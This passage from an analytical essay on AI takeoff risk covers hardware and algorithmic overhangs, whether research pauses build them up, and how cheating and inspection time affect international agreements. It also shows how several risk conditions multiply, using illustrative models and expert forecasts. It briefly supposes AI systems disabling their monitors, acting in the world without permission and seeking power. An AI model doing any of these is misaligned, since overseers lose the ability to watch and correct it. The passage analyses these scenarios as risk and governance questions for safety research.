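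Governments could order the same change in an emergency and compensate the companies. In wartime, a state that wanted AI for weapons design or cyberattacks might consider the loss of commercial services minor by comparison.

The leading laboratories may not always have a large reserve of outside compute to draw on. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than the total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production did.

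This would reduce the compute that a frontier developer could suddenly rent from others, but increase the compute that a single company could redirect without needing a seller's agreement or signing a large contract that might attract attention. The total stock of compute is also growing quickly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by December 2027. If the stock sold by the end of 2025 grew 2.6-fold a year, as computing capacity recently has, it would reach about 135 million by then.

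### Getting more from the same chips

Better algorithms could let existing chips do more. If researchers halved the number of operations needed to generate a token, the cluster that ran 700,000 copies could run 1.4 million as soon as the company installed the new software. If they could train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the 100-day run would take ten days. Any company with enough chips could do the same once the method became known.

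Operations per second also understate how quickly the capacity to run AI is growing. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Its measure includes memory and the connections between chips, which limit long tasks. If the trend continues, memory limits will reduce the number of copies by less than they do now.

Nobody knows how much further algorithms could improve, but people seem to learn from far less text than current models do. At the speed of thought Epoch AI assumes, a person would think through fewer than 2 billion tokens in twenty years of eight-hour days. The model in the example trained on more than 10,000 times as many. An algorithm that could learn as much from 2 billion tokens, using the same number of operations per token, would finish training on that cluster in about 15 minutes.

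This comparison is very loose. People also learn from what they see and do, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution. Perhaps no algorithm can make up for all that. But the comparison shows why a post-AGI overhang could be large even when every chip is in use. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the first AGI could start looking for better algorithms at once, and each improvement would let the same hardware run more copies or make them more capable. Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that current AI could not yet keep such a process accelerating by itself.

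A chip shortage offers little protection against this kind of overhang. It gives companies a stronger reason to look for efficient algorithms, and a company that found one could run it on the chips it already had.

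## Whether a pause builds up an overhang

Chips are scarce in 2026, but if governments paused frontier AI research while companies kept building data centers, developers would resume with far more hardware than they had when they stopped. Critics of a pause argue that the takeoff would then be faster and more dangerous than without a pause.

### The case for going early

The argument has four premises:

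1. The pause stops research that makes AI more capable.
2. The stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.
3. When the pause ends, developers use the extra chips, and AI passes through each stage faster than it would have without a pause.
4. The danger from this extra speed outweighs whatever people gained by waiting.

Whether the first two hold depends on the rules. The simplest pause the AI Futures Project proposes would make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. They would keep earning money from their chips and so have a reason to buy more. The project also warns that companies might stockpile training data for later and that their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run, so some software progress would build up along with the hardware. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, but a long ban on larger models might make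 investors less willing to pay for chips.

A longer pause builds up a larger overhang. If compute quadruples every year, as in Gan's scenario, a two-week pause like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026 adds only about 5 percent to the compute available. A one-year pause leaves developers with four times as much compute, and a five-year pause with about a thousand times as much.

Some people who worried about AI concluded that it should advance early, while computing power was scarce. The most capable systems would then need much of the world's hardware, so no single breakthrough could suddenly allow thousands of fast copies of an AI to run. OpenAI made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman. The essay favored a slow takeoff that started soon, partly because less spare computing power would have built up.

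MIRI calls the hardware overhang case for racing ahead "a pretty bad argument" in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI argues that even an AI that needed a large share of the world's hardware might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, so people could soon face a thousand faster AIs anyway. It sees plenty of room for such improvements, since a data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. MIRI also says that training itself creates an overhang.

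MIRI's other objection is that building stronger AI as early as possible does nothing to solve alignment. Nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and MIRI doubts that people would learn how by dealing with a series of stronger systems. MIRI also says Altman's argument was an excuse, because he later rushed to build much more computing hardware. Anyone who feared an overhang would want chip production to grow slowly, so this is a fair reason to doubt his motives, but it doesn't affect whether his argument is correct.

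These replies weaken the case for developing AI early more than they weaken the warning about pauses. Even if early development cannot prevent a sudden leap, a pause might still make one larger.

### How quickly a laboratory catches up

In Gan's takeoff scenario, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles each year for a model of given capability. Let t be the date at which a laboratory would have reached some level of capability without a pause, and t′ the date at which it does so after pausing. If the pause starts at date z and lasts for d, with everything measured in years, then

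2^t′ = 2^t + 2^z · (2^d − 1).

Without a pause, the takeoff lasts 1.5 years, or 18 months. If the laboratory instead waits for a year at the start, the right-hand side for the final level is 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, which makes t′ about 1.94 years, or 23 months. The year-long pause therefore delays the end of the takeoff by only five months, because the climb takes just over 11 months instead of 18 once research resumes.

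The third premise is therefore correct in this model. Just after the pause, the laboratory progresses twice as fast as it would have at the same capability level without a pause, and it is still progressing 35 percent faster at the end. But t′ is always later than t, so the laboratory is never ahead of where it would have been on that date without a pause.

The takeoff shortens by nearly seven months, about six of them from the lower half of the capability range. The upper half, where most of the danger lies, shrinks from 2.9 months to 2.1. A later pause would shorten the upper half more, to 1.5 months if the pause started halfway up the range, around month 15.

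### A pause that teaches nothing

The clearest test of the fourth premise is a pause in which safety research achieves nothing. If compute didn't grow, such a pause could only add risk, because people would live with the current model for another year. When compute does grow, the effect on risk depends on when the pause starts.

State hazard, the danger that builds up each month while an AI model exists, rises during the wait. It then falls below what it would have been without the wait, because the laboratory spends less time at each later level of capability. Step hazard, the danger of each gain in capability, doesn't change in Gan's main model, because the laboratory still makes the same gains.

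A twelve-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard during the wait, because the first model is not very dangerous. The faster climb afterward reduces the hazard by 0.201. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls from 75 to about 70 percent, even though nobody has learned anything. The extra compute makes the pause safer here, the opposite of what the overhang argument predicts.

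The later the pause starts, the less it reduces the total risk. A pause starting at month 12.8 has no effect, because a year with the model available then adds as much hazard as the faster climb removes. For a pause starting at month 15, the same formulas give a risk of about 83 percent.

This result depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. Gan notes that faster progress after a pause could add risk if hazard rose more steeply than that. Suppose the monthly step hazard grew with the square of the speed, and the full-speed risk was still 75 percent. The useless pause at the start would then raise the risk to about 78 percent instead of lowering it to 70. We can't tell from the model which assumption about hazard and speed is closer to the truth.

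The reduction in state hazard also depends on the danger ending when the takeoff does. If the strongest models remained dangerous afterward, reaching them sooner would help less.

### Using the extra compute for safety

A laboratory does not have to use its extra compute to catch up. At full speed, it gives half its compute to capability research. After a year's wait, it has four times as much compute at every stage, so an eighth of its compute is as much as half was before. With that share, it can repeat its old research path exactly, reaching every level of capability a year late. If compute grew only 2.6-fold in a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the world's recent growth, the laboratory would need about a fifth of its compute to do this.

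The rest of the compute can go to customers or to safety research. These are the probabilities of catastrophe in Gan's scenario when the laboratory pauses for twelve months near the start:

| Safety research during the pause | Use of compute after the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of compute | 50% capability research, 5% safety | 20% |
| 55% of compute | 12.5% capability research, 5% safety | 15% |
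| All compute | 12.5% capability research, 5% safety | 9% |
| All compute | 12.5% capability research, 87.5% safety | 2% |

In the first row, the laboratory pauses six weeks into the takeoff and then races to catch up. The risk is still far below the 75 percent for no pause. But it is higher than for a laboratory that repeats its old path, mainly because the racing laboratory finishes a little over six months sooner and has that much less time for safety research.

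The plans in the lower rows require more sacrifice, and the last one leaves customers with nothing until the takeoff ends. All four figures also use a value for the productivity of safety research that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the true value were 69 percent of that, the last plan would leave a risk of 8 percent.

The overhang argument could still be right if safety research is worth much more with stronger models. A pause at the start gives researchers twelve extra months with a weak model, but they lose almost seven months with later models during the race to catch up. If the same amount of compute went to safety throughout, they would finish with less knowledge only if the lost months were about 1.8 times as productive as the months of the pause. That is possible, but most of the lost months involve models from the lower half of the capability range, so it would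 not be enough if research became more productive only with the strongest models.

A laboratory would repeat the old path only if it held back after the pause ended. A company that fears its competitors would want to put half its compute back into capability research at once, so regulators would have to keep limiting that share. In a 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged, and he prefers a system in which developers must meet safety standards before each new stage.

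### Overhangs in other technologies

Another way to test the argument is to look at the history of other technologies. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for cases where something held a technology back while its inputs kept improving, and where progress was then unusually fast until it returned to its old trend. He found no clear examples.

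This is evidence against assuming that a technology will return to its trend once people lift a restriction. Progress usually depends on more than one input. Engineers learn from building each version, and a pause stops that learning even if materials get cheaper. Specialists may also move to other work, and firms may lose skills they don't practice.

The finding applies only partly to AI. A war or an economic depression that stops one technology often holds back its inputs too, so history may contain few fair tests of whether a pause builds up an overhang. AI developers can also use extra chips for larger training runs within weeks, whereas extra steel does not improve a bridge's design. Finally, AI that helps with research could replace some of the specialists who had left.

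Progress doesn't fully return to trend in Gan's model either. After a year's pause, the laboratory makes up seven of the twelve months by the end of the takeoff. Partial catch-up like this would be easy to miss in a rough historical record, but it could still matter for AI if most of the danger came in the last few months.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Growing compute causes a different problem when rival countries pause together. In Gan's scenario with a leader and a follower six months behind, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both race at full speed. A joint pause with safety research lowers this to 27 percent if it lasts one year, 7 percent if it lasts two and 2.3 percent if it lasts three. These figures assume that both countries comply and that the first to finish the takeoff ends the danger from both. If the danger lasts until both have finished, the chance of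 catastrophe is still 79 percent with a two-year pause.

Longer pauses are safer, but they also make cheating more tempting. If the follower secretly resumed research on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. After complying for a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.74 months. The time falls because the follower has more chips, even though neither country's AI has improved and the visible gap between them is the same.

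Inspectors therefore have less and less time to catch a cheat. In Gan's game between the two countries, inspectors can deter cheating if they have about a 32 percent chance of discovering it before the follower catches up. If catching up takes 12 months, they need enough monitoring to uncover an ongoing violation in about 31 months on average. If it takes six months, they need twice as much monitoring.

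Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains by cooperating instead of racing, which is 1.5 in the game's payoffs. At the cost Gan assumes, that is enough to fund the monitoring needed to deter cheating as long as the follower takes at least 6.9 months to catch up. The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

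The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the example:

| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart its own program | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | month 25.5 |
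| The follower has as much compute as the leader | it cannot start |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the agreement ends on schedule at month 36 and the leader restarts.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs to illustrate the mechanism, and the follower's path comes from the AI Futures Project's guesses about its lag and catch-up time. The dates therefore can't be used to predict how long a real treaty would last. The payoffs also assume less danger than the rest of the scenario does. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, cooperation can last only from month 6.1, when the threat to restart becomes believable, to month 10.4. If the risk from full-speed development is 25 percent instead of 75, cooperation fails almost immediately because the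 countries have less to gain from it.

Gan also treats overtaking the frozen frontier as a decisive victory. In the same simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish the takeoff first. Cheating is as valuable as Gan assumes only if the follower can use its temporary lead to gain something, such as a military advantage.

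Carlsmith questions a more basic assumption, that each country would prefer to race whatever the other did. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country alone races and 10 percent if neither does. If victory is worth 100 to your country, racing alone is worth 50 on average. Holding back is better if your country values the shared outcome above about 56, because a 90 percent chance of it is worth more than 50.

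If both governments saw the risks this way, neither would want to cheat on an agreement that the other was keeping. They would mainly need confidence in each other. But Carlsmith adds that a government may not believe in the danger at all, and would then race even if its rival had stopped.

### Plan A and limits on hardware

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, which would test an agreement for much longer than three years. As Gan describes it, the pause would begin once AI had reached the level of top human experts. The United States and China would each declare their compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and developers could train models only in audited facilities. Research would also be open to inspection. Semafor, however, describes the pause as lasting only "a couple of years".

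At the growth rate Gan assumes, compute would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause, making research on a model of a given capability about 32 times as fast. A secret project with 0.1 percent of a country's chips in 2040 would have as much compute as the whole country had in 2035. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year, it would still increase about 120-fold over the pause, and the project would need less than 1 percent of the chips to match the country's 2035 total.

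According to Gan, the AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. But Plan A also promises rapid economic growth from the AI that already exists. According to Semafor, even current AI could drive years of growth if more data centers were built. Those data centers would add to the overhang.

Governments could limit hardware as well as research. If compute stopped growing, a follower that needed 12 months to catch up when an agreement began would still need at least that long two years later. Developers would also have no new stock of chips to use when the pause ended or collapsed. A production cap would continue to constrain them after the agreement ended, because the missing chips would take time to build, whereas a limit on how companies use their chips would end with the agreement.

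A cap would work better if it covered factories as well as finished chips. A country that kept building factories during the pause could expand production quickly afterward, while one starting from nothing would need four or five years to build an advanced chip factory. Because only a few companies make advanced chips, production should be easier to monitor than research, at least until other countries develop their own supply.

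A cap on the stock of chips would hurt people who use existing AI. Hospitals, schools and businesses would have to share a fixed amount of computing power, though more efficient software would let them do more with it. A cap would also leave in place the chips already in use, which could be enough for a very large training run. Governments might therefore prefer to let the stock grow slowly, so that monitoring had time to improve.

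In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty that would control how people use chips. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

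The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, they could reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need around two years to reach the upper one. A secret project would therefore have to combine many small groups of chips or find much better algorithms.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and try to find existing ones through company reports, power use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. But tracking chips doesn't stop their number from growing, so countries that relied on it alone could still face an overhang if the treaty collapsed. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades and give chips a long time to accumulate.

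The treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, because better algorithms could make training runs below the limit more dangerous every year. A hardware cap has the same weakness, since researchers could keep improving algorithms with very little equipment, and their results would be ready to use on every chip when the pause ended.

### How much time restraint could buy

Carlsmith tries to estimate how serious that weakness is, citing research by Ho and colleagues (2024) which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could reach the level where the leader paused in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. These efficiency gains might slow during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments,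 or speed up if AI did more of the research.

Carlsmith concludes from this that a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building world-threatening AI for at least a few years by controlling compute. He is much more doubtful about pauses lasting decades. But he expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research, so even a short pause could be worthwhile.

He also compares the benefit of waiting with its cost. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. In Gan's scenario, the first year of delay cuts that risk by far more. Carlsmith thinks such gains are easy to achieve for at least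 a few years, though perhaps not for decades, so he disagrees with people who would continue a pause until AI was almost certainly safe.

The comparison assumes a pause that works perfectly and has no side effects. Carlsmith lists overhangs among the possible side effects, but he describes a somewhat different danger, in which society has to absorb years of accumulated AI progress at once. Laboratories could be well prepared for the restart even if schools, courts and employers were not.

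He worries more that a strict international system might concentrate power in one government or project. Democracies could also lose their lead if authoritarian rivals used the pause to catch up. These risks would probably grow the longer the pause lasted, because countries would need more intrusive inspections to find secret research as algorithms improved.

Before a country could safely end a pause, international inspectors would have to judge whether its next system was safe, and they might need to see its most valuable algorithms. If an inspector passed these to a rival, the rival's secret program would advance and other countries would have less time. Governments could refuse to show the algorithms, but then nobody else could check their safety claims. Carlsmith thinks better verification technology might help, but he expects this problem to be a significant barrier to cooperation between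 rivals.

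## When several of these conditions hold at once

A pause would be even harder to maintain during a war or a pandemic. Other things going wrong as powerful AI arrives is the remaining item on Christiano's list, and it raises the question of how much more dangerous the conditions are together than apart.

### Crises that have nothing to do with AI

A crisis can make an AI catastrophe more likely by taking up the attention of the people who would have to prevent it. In the weeks after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, American leaders worked on little besides the financial system. If an AI company had told them then that one of its models was disabling its monitors, they might have left the problem to junior staff.

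Crises also weaken institutions for years. A pandemic exhausts public agencies, and a financial crisis leaves governments with less money to pay inspectors. A war can end the contacts between states that an agreement on AI depends on.

An emergency can also create strong pressure to use AI before anyone has tested it properly. Suppose a pandemic is killing 10,000 people a day and a new AI system could design a drug that stops it. During a month of safety tests, 300,000 people would die. Using the system at once might well be right, but the developer might then drop its restrictions on other uses too and never restore them.

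Some crises would slow AI development. A financial crash could cut off the investment that pays for new data centers. A war over Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of advanced chips. But existing chips outside the war zone would keep running, and the governments involved would have more reason to use them for weapons and cyberattacks.

### Crises that AI causes

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI itself could cause a series of crises. They expect that once AI can replace human researchers, it will produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, unless people agree to slow down. In their simple model, this requires about a thousand times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Because physical experiments are slow, they raise the requirement to 10,000 times, and they still expect AI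 to exceed it by a wide margin. The estimate depends on AI first matching total human research effort and then continuing to improve quickly.

Such progress would confront people with what MacAskill and Moorhouse call grand challenges, developments where how people handle them greatly affects how well the future goes. These include the loss of control over AI, engineered diseases, swarms of insect-sized drones, much larger nuclear arsenals, and armies or bureaucracies that obey one person without question. New technology would also help with defense, for example by detecting new diseases early, but only if people built it in time.

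Faster technological progress is dangerous because some things, such as human thought, elections and negotiations, don't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to keeping technological progress at its ordinary pace while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

An example with invented numbers shows how this makes crises coincide. Suppose ten major crises begin at random times over a century, and each takes two years to resolve. On average, 0.2 crises are under way at any moment, and two or more overlap about 2 percent of the time. If the same ten crises begin within a decade and still take two years each, an average of two are under way at once, and two or more overlap about 59 percent of the time. "Other things going wrong" would then be normal during the takeoff.

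Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks that if AI turns out badly, the cause is more likely to be a combination of problems than any single one. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he calls this a "hot mess" and compares it to the start of the First World War, when no country intended a four-year global conflict.

In one of his examples, people blame AI for losing their jobs, and the backlash slows the construction of data centers. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies save it for their richest customers, which makes inequality worse. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack. The US government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and the national security agencies. Rumors spread about what these models can do, and one or two turn out to be true when a model acts in the outside world without permission. China stops publishing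 its own models and starts a secret program. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to attack.

None of the steps before the last is a catastrophe, and some are understandable reactions to earlier events. Withholding models after a terrorist attack could prevent another attack, but it also hides the state of AI from outsiders, including the rival government.

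Any particular story of this kind is unlikely. If it had eight steps, each with a 70 percent chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole sequence happening would be about 6 percent. Barak presents his story as a rough outline of one possibility among many. His broader guess is hard to test, since he uses "hot mess" for any bad outcome without a single identifiable cause. He also thinks AI will more likely than not turn out very well.

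### How the effects multiply

Two conditions can multiply each other's effects. If fragmentation doubles the number of defectors and rapid progress doubles the share that nobody catches in time, the number of successful defectors quadruples.

Suppose the cumulative hazard from AI is 0.05 when none of the conditions holds. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9 percent. Now suppose that rapid progress, hard alignment, tense politics, fragmentation and a hardware overhang each double the hazard. One condition alone raises the probability to 9.5 percent, an increase of 4.6 percentage points. All five together multiply the hazard by 32, to 1.6, which raises the probability to about 80 percent. Adding five separate increases of 4.6 points would give only 28 percent.

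| Conditions present | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe | Estimate from adding separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 18% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 33% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 55% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.60 | 80% | 28% |

In this example, removing one condition lowers the risk by 25 percentage points when all five are present, but by less than five points when it is the only one. So the value of easing tension between the United States and China, for instance, depends on how fast AI is advancing and how well alignment is going. Halving the hazard reduces the probability of catastrophe by the most percentage points when that probability starts at 75 percent and falls to 50.

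The starting hazard and the doublings are invented. Measuring a condition's effect would require comparing many takeoffs with and without it, and nobody has seen even one. The result is also very sensitive to the factor chosen. If each condition multiplied the hazard by 1.5, all five would give a 32 percent risk of catastrophe, and if each tripled it, catastrophe would be almost certain. The example therefore shows only how conditions could combine, not how large the real danger is.

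The conditions would combine less strongly if their effects overlapped. Suppose the first condition doubles the hazard, but each later one raises it by only half because part of its effect is already present. All five together would then give a risk of about 40 percent. Effects can also reach a limit. In the racing models, tension makes developers take fewer precautions, but once they take none, more tension has no further effect on their precautions. If such limits kept the hazard from rising more than eightfold, the risk would never exceed 33 percent.

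Some conditions add a new danger instead of worsening existing ones. For example, an engineered virus could kill people whether or not any AI company cut corners. If each of the five conditions added 0.05 to the hazard without changing the effects of the others, the total hazard would be 0.30 and the risk about 26 percent, close to the estimate from simple addition.

The risk also depends on whether the conditions tend to occur together. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance and doubles the hazard. If they occur independently, the average risk is about 16 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that all five occur and a 70 percent chance that none does, the average rises to 27 percent, even though each condition is still 30 percent likely. Some clustering is plausible, because rivalry between states encourages faster development, and a government that cannot pass a law at home may also struggle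 to negotiate abroad.

### Conditions that make each other worse

Rapid progress and hard alignment are dangerous together because there can be enough spare time to handle either one but not both. Suppose alignment research needs 12 months and the takeoff lasts 18. Researchers would still finish in time if alignment needed 16 months instead, or if the takeoff lasted only 13. If both happened, they would finish three months late.

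Speed could even be harmless if alignment were easy enough. Barak argues that when AI systems help build their successors, misalignment will probably either grow or shrink with each generation, since it would take a remarkable coincidence for it to stay the same. After twenty generations, a 10 percent decrease each time would leave about an eighth of the original misalignment, while a 10 percent increase each time would make it almost seven times as large. Rapid progress would bring either result sooner. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink with enough effort and investment, but he treats the question as open.

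A high alignment tax does more harm when there are many developers. Suppose that with a low tax each developer has a 1 percent chance of dropping its restrictions, independently of the others, and that a high tax raises this to 5 percent. The chance that at least one developer defects is then:

| | 3 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Low alignment tax** | 3% | 18% |
| **High alignment tax** | 14% | 64% |

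The high alignment tax adds 11 percentage points with three developers and 46 with twenty. Lowering the tax would therefore remove much of the danger of fragmentation.

International tension is more dangerous in a short takeoff, when a small lead quickly becomes a large one. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two equally able states each choose a safety level of 2/(m·e), where m is decisiveness and e is enmity. Both take full precautions if m is 2 and e is 0.5, and they still do if only one of these numbers doubles. If both double, the safety level falls to 0.5 and the probability of disaster rises from zero to 50 percent.

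A short takeoff also leaves less time to defuse a confrontation. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at ten times the speed it would have lasted 31 hours, and President John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

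If many companies own the chips, a hardware overhang lets more developers make a sudden jump. Suppose a newly discovered algorithm could quickly produce a dangerous model on 2 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's central estimates, none of the five leading American developers used that many at the end of 2025. If each developer's compute grew 2.6-fold over the following year, four of them would have enough, and everyone's safety would depend on all four choosing not to build it.

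Fragmentation also has an advantage here, because it divides the hardware among developers. A single company with all 6.1 million H100-equivalents used by the five developers could have trained that model in 2025. A merger would leave fewer developers to watch but could make a dangerous jump possible sooner.

### Conditions that partly cancel out

Hard alignment could make cooperation easier if people recognized the difficulty, as Christiano hoped. Suppose the difficulty doubles the hazard from 0.05 to 0.10, but evidence of it also persuades governments to cooperate. If cooperation halves the hazard, the effects cancel out. If cooperation cuts the hazard by 60 percent, the risk is about 3.9 percent, lower than if alignment had been easier and governments had not cooperated.

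This offset requires visible failures and governments that can agree and act, so bad politics does extra damage by preventing it. A smaller crisis caused by AI might have the same effect as evidence of hard alignment, but governments don't always respond to danger quickly. Barak contrasts the fast reaction to COVID-19 with the slow reaction to climate change, and suggests that AI may resemble climate change if its harms are gradual, spread out and politically contested.

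Concentrating AI development could reduce the danger from competition but make abuse of power more likely. Barak describes this as a conflict between control and distribution. The risk of terrorism or runaway AI is a reason to restrict access to powerful models, but the risk of dictatorship is a reason to spread access widely and make companies and governments more open about how they use AI. He accepts safety restrictions but wants them to address specific, measurable risks.

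Suppose, again with purely illustrative figures, that merging all the AI companies halves a hazard of 0.20 from competition but adds a hazard of 0.12 that a small group seizes permanent power. If such a seizure is about as bad as losing control to AI, the merger does slightly more harm than good, because it raises the total hazard from 0.20 to 0.22. If the hazard from competition starts at 0.40, the merger lowers the total from 0.40 to 0.32. So the merger could be a mistake when progress is slow and relations are friendly, but an improvement when several of Christiano's conditions already hold.

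Some proposals for preventing a small group from taking over would deliberately keep AI development fragmented. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Barak wants courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI too, so they can monitor the government.

He also proposes using AI to monitor how officials use AI. An AI monitor could read far more documents than a human inspector. Its owners could also let it see secrets they would never show an outsider, because they could erase its memory afterward. This might allow some central control with less risk of abuse, but it would work only if the monitor were trustworthy, which is harder to guarantee when alignment is difficult.

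### Counting the same danger twice

Christiano's six conditions overlap. A hardware overhang is dangerous partly because it allows rapid progress, and rivalry between two states is partly a form of fragmentation, since each state has its own AI program. War is both a result of bad politics and an example of other things going wrong.

Suppose an overhang did harm only by speeding up AI progress. If the example already doubled the hazard for rapid progress, it should not be doubled again for the overhang, and the total risk would be 55 percent instead of 80. If rivalry also did harm only by increasing the number of competing developers, the risk would fall to 33 percent.

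Both overlaps are partial. An overhang also lets a developer defect without building anything outsiders could see, and a huge number of AI copies would be hard to supervise even if progress were slow. Rivalry can start a war even when each country has only one AI project. To avoid double counting, a forecaster could estimate how much an overhang would raise the risk at the same pace of progress, and count only that amount.

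The starting figure can lead to the same mistake. The AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent risk is already for a takeoff at full speed, so raising it further because progress might be rapid would count speed twice.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Forecasters have estimated how some of these conditions would change the risk from AI. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). They asked each person which future events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

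Eight superforecasters and eleven experts then made careful forecasts on a selection of the questions. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25 percent on average, and the experts put it at 16.8 percent. Each person also estimated what the chance would be if a particular event happened. Dividing this estimate by the person's original one gives a factor that is above 1 if the event would make them more worried.

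Several of the events resemble Christiano's conditions. These are the average factors:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| An AI arms race between the US and China, or very high private investment with no dominant company, by 2030 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| A sharp fall in charitable giving, or a sharp rise in corruption or autocracy, by 2050 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
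| Experts think a pathogen that could cause extinction is possible and will become cheap to make, by 2030 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| High spending on compute, very difficult alignment and too little political attention to safety, by 2070 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

The experts gave their largest factor to the event that combines several conditions, while an arms race or failing institutions alone hardly changed their estimates. We would expect this if the conditions were much more dangerous together than separately. But the experts did not give a factor for hard alignment alone, so hard alignment might explain most of the increase by itself.

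The experts' average factors come from only four to six people per question, so one person can change an average a great deal. Four experts with a factor of 1 and one with a factor of 17 would also average 4.2. One superforecaster had this kind of effect on another question, about AI systems locking many people out of their money, elections or housing. That person raised their estimate of the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 percent, which brought the superforecasters' average factor to 13.4. The other seven averaged about 1.

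An event can also have a noticeable effect when its factor is near 1, because the original estimate already allows for the event. If someone gives an event a 50 percent chance and a factor of 1.5, the factor without the event must be 0.5 for the two to average 1. The person therefore thinks the risk is three times as high with the event as without it.

McCaslin and colleagues tested a combination of events directly. They asked the superforecasters about all sixteen ways in which four events could happen or not:

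- AI systems lock many people out of their money, elections or housing by 2030.
- Experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will become cheap to make.
- AI unintentionally kills more than a million people by 2050, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat.
- Developers shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it is seeking power.

Seven superforecasters answered. By then their average estimate of the extinction risk had risen to 0.94 percent, mainly because two of them had become more worried. The risk would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10 percent, if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did.

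Multiplying the four separate factors from the earlier survey would give about 1,400, which is impossible because even certain extinction is only 106 times as likely as 0.94 percent. The gap suggests that the events overlap as warnings. Once AI has killed a million people, learning that another system sought power is less surprising. But the two surveys had different starting estimates and averaged the answers differently, so the gap doesn't measure the overlap. Most of the four events are signs of dangerous AI, not conditions like fragmentation or an overhang, which might combine differently.

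There is little evidence that anyone can forecast such distant events accurately. The forecasters found conditional questions difficult, and some at first gave contradictory answers. The experts were not a representative sample, since most of the people the organizers recruited were already very worried about AI. The main survey dates from 2023, and both groups have seen much AI progress since then.

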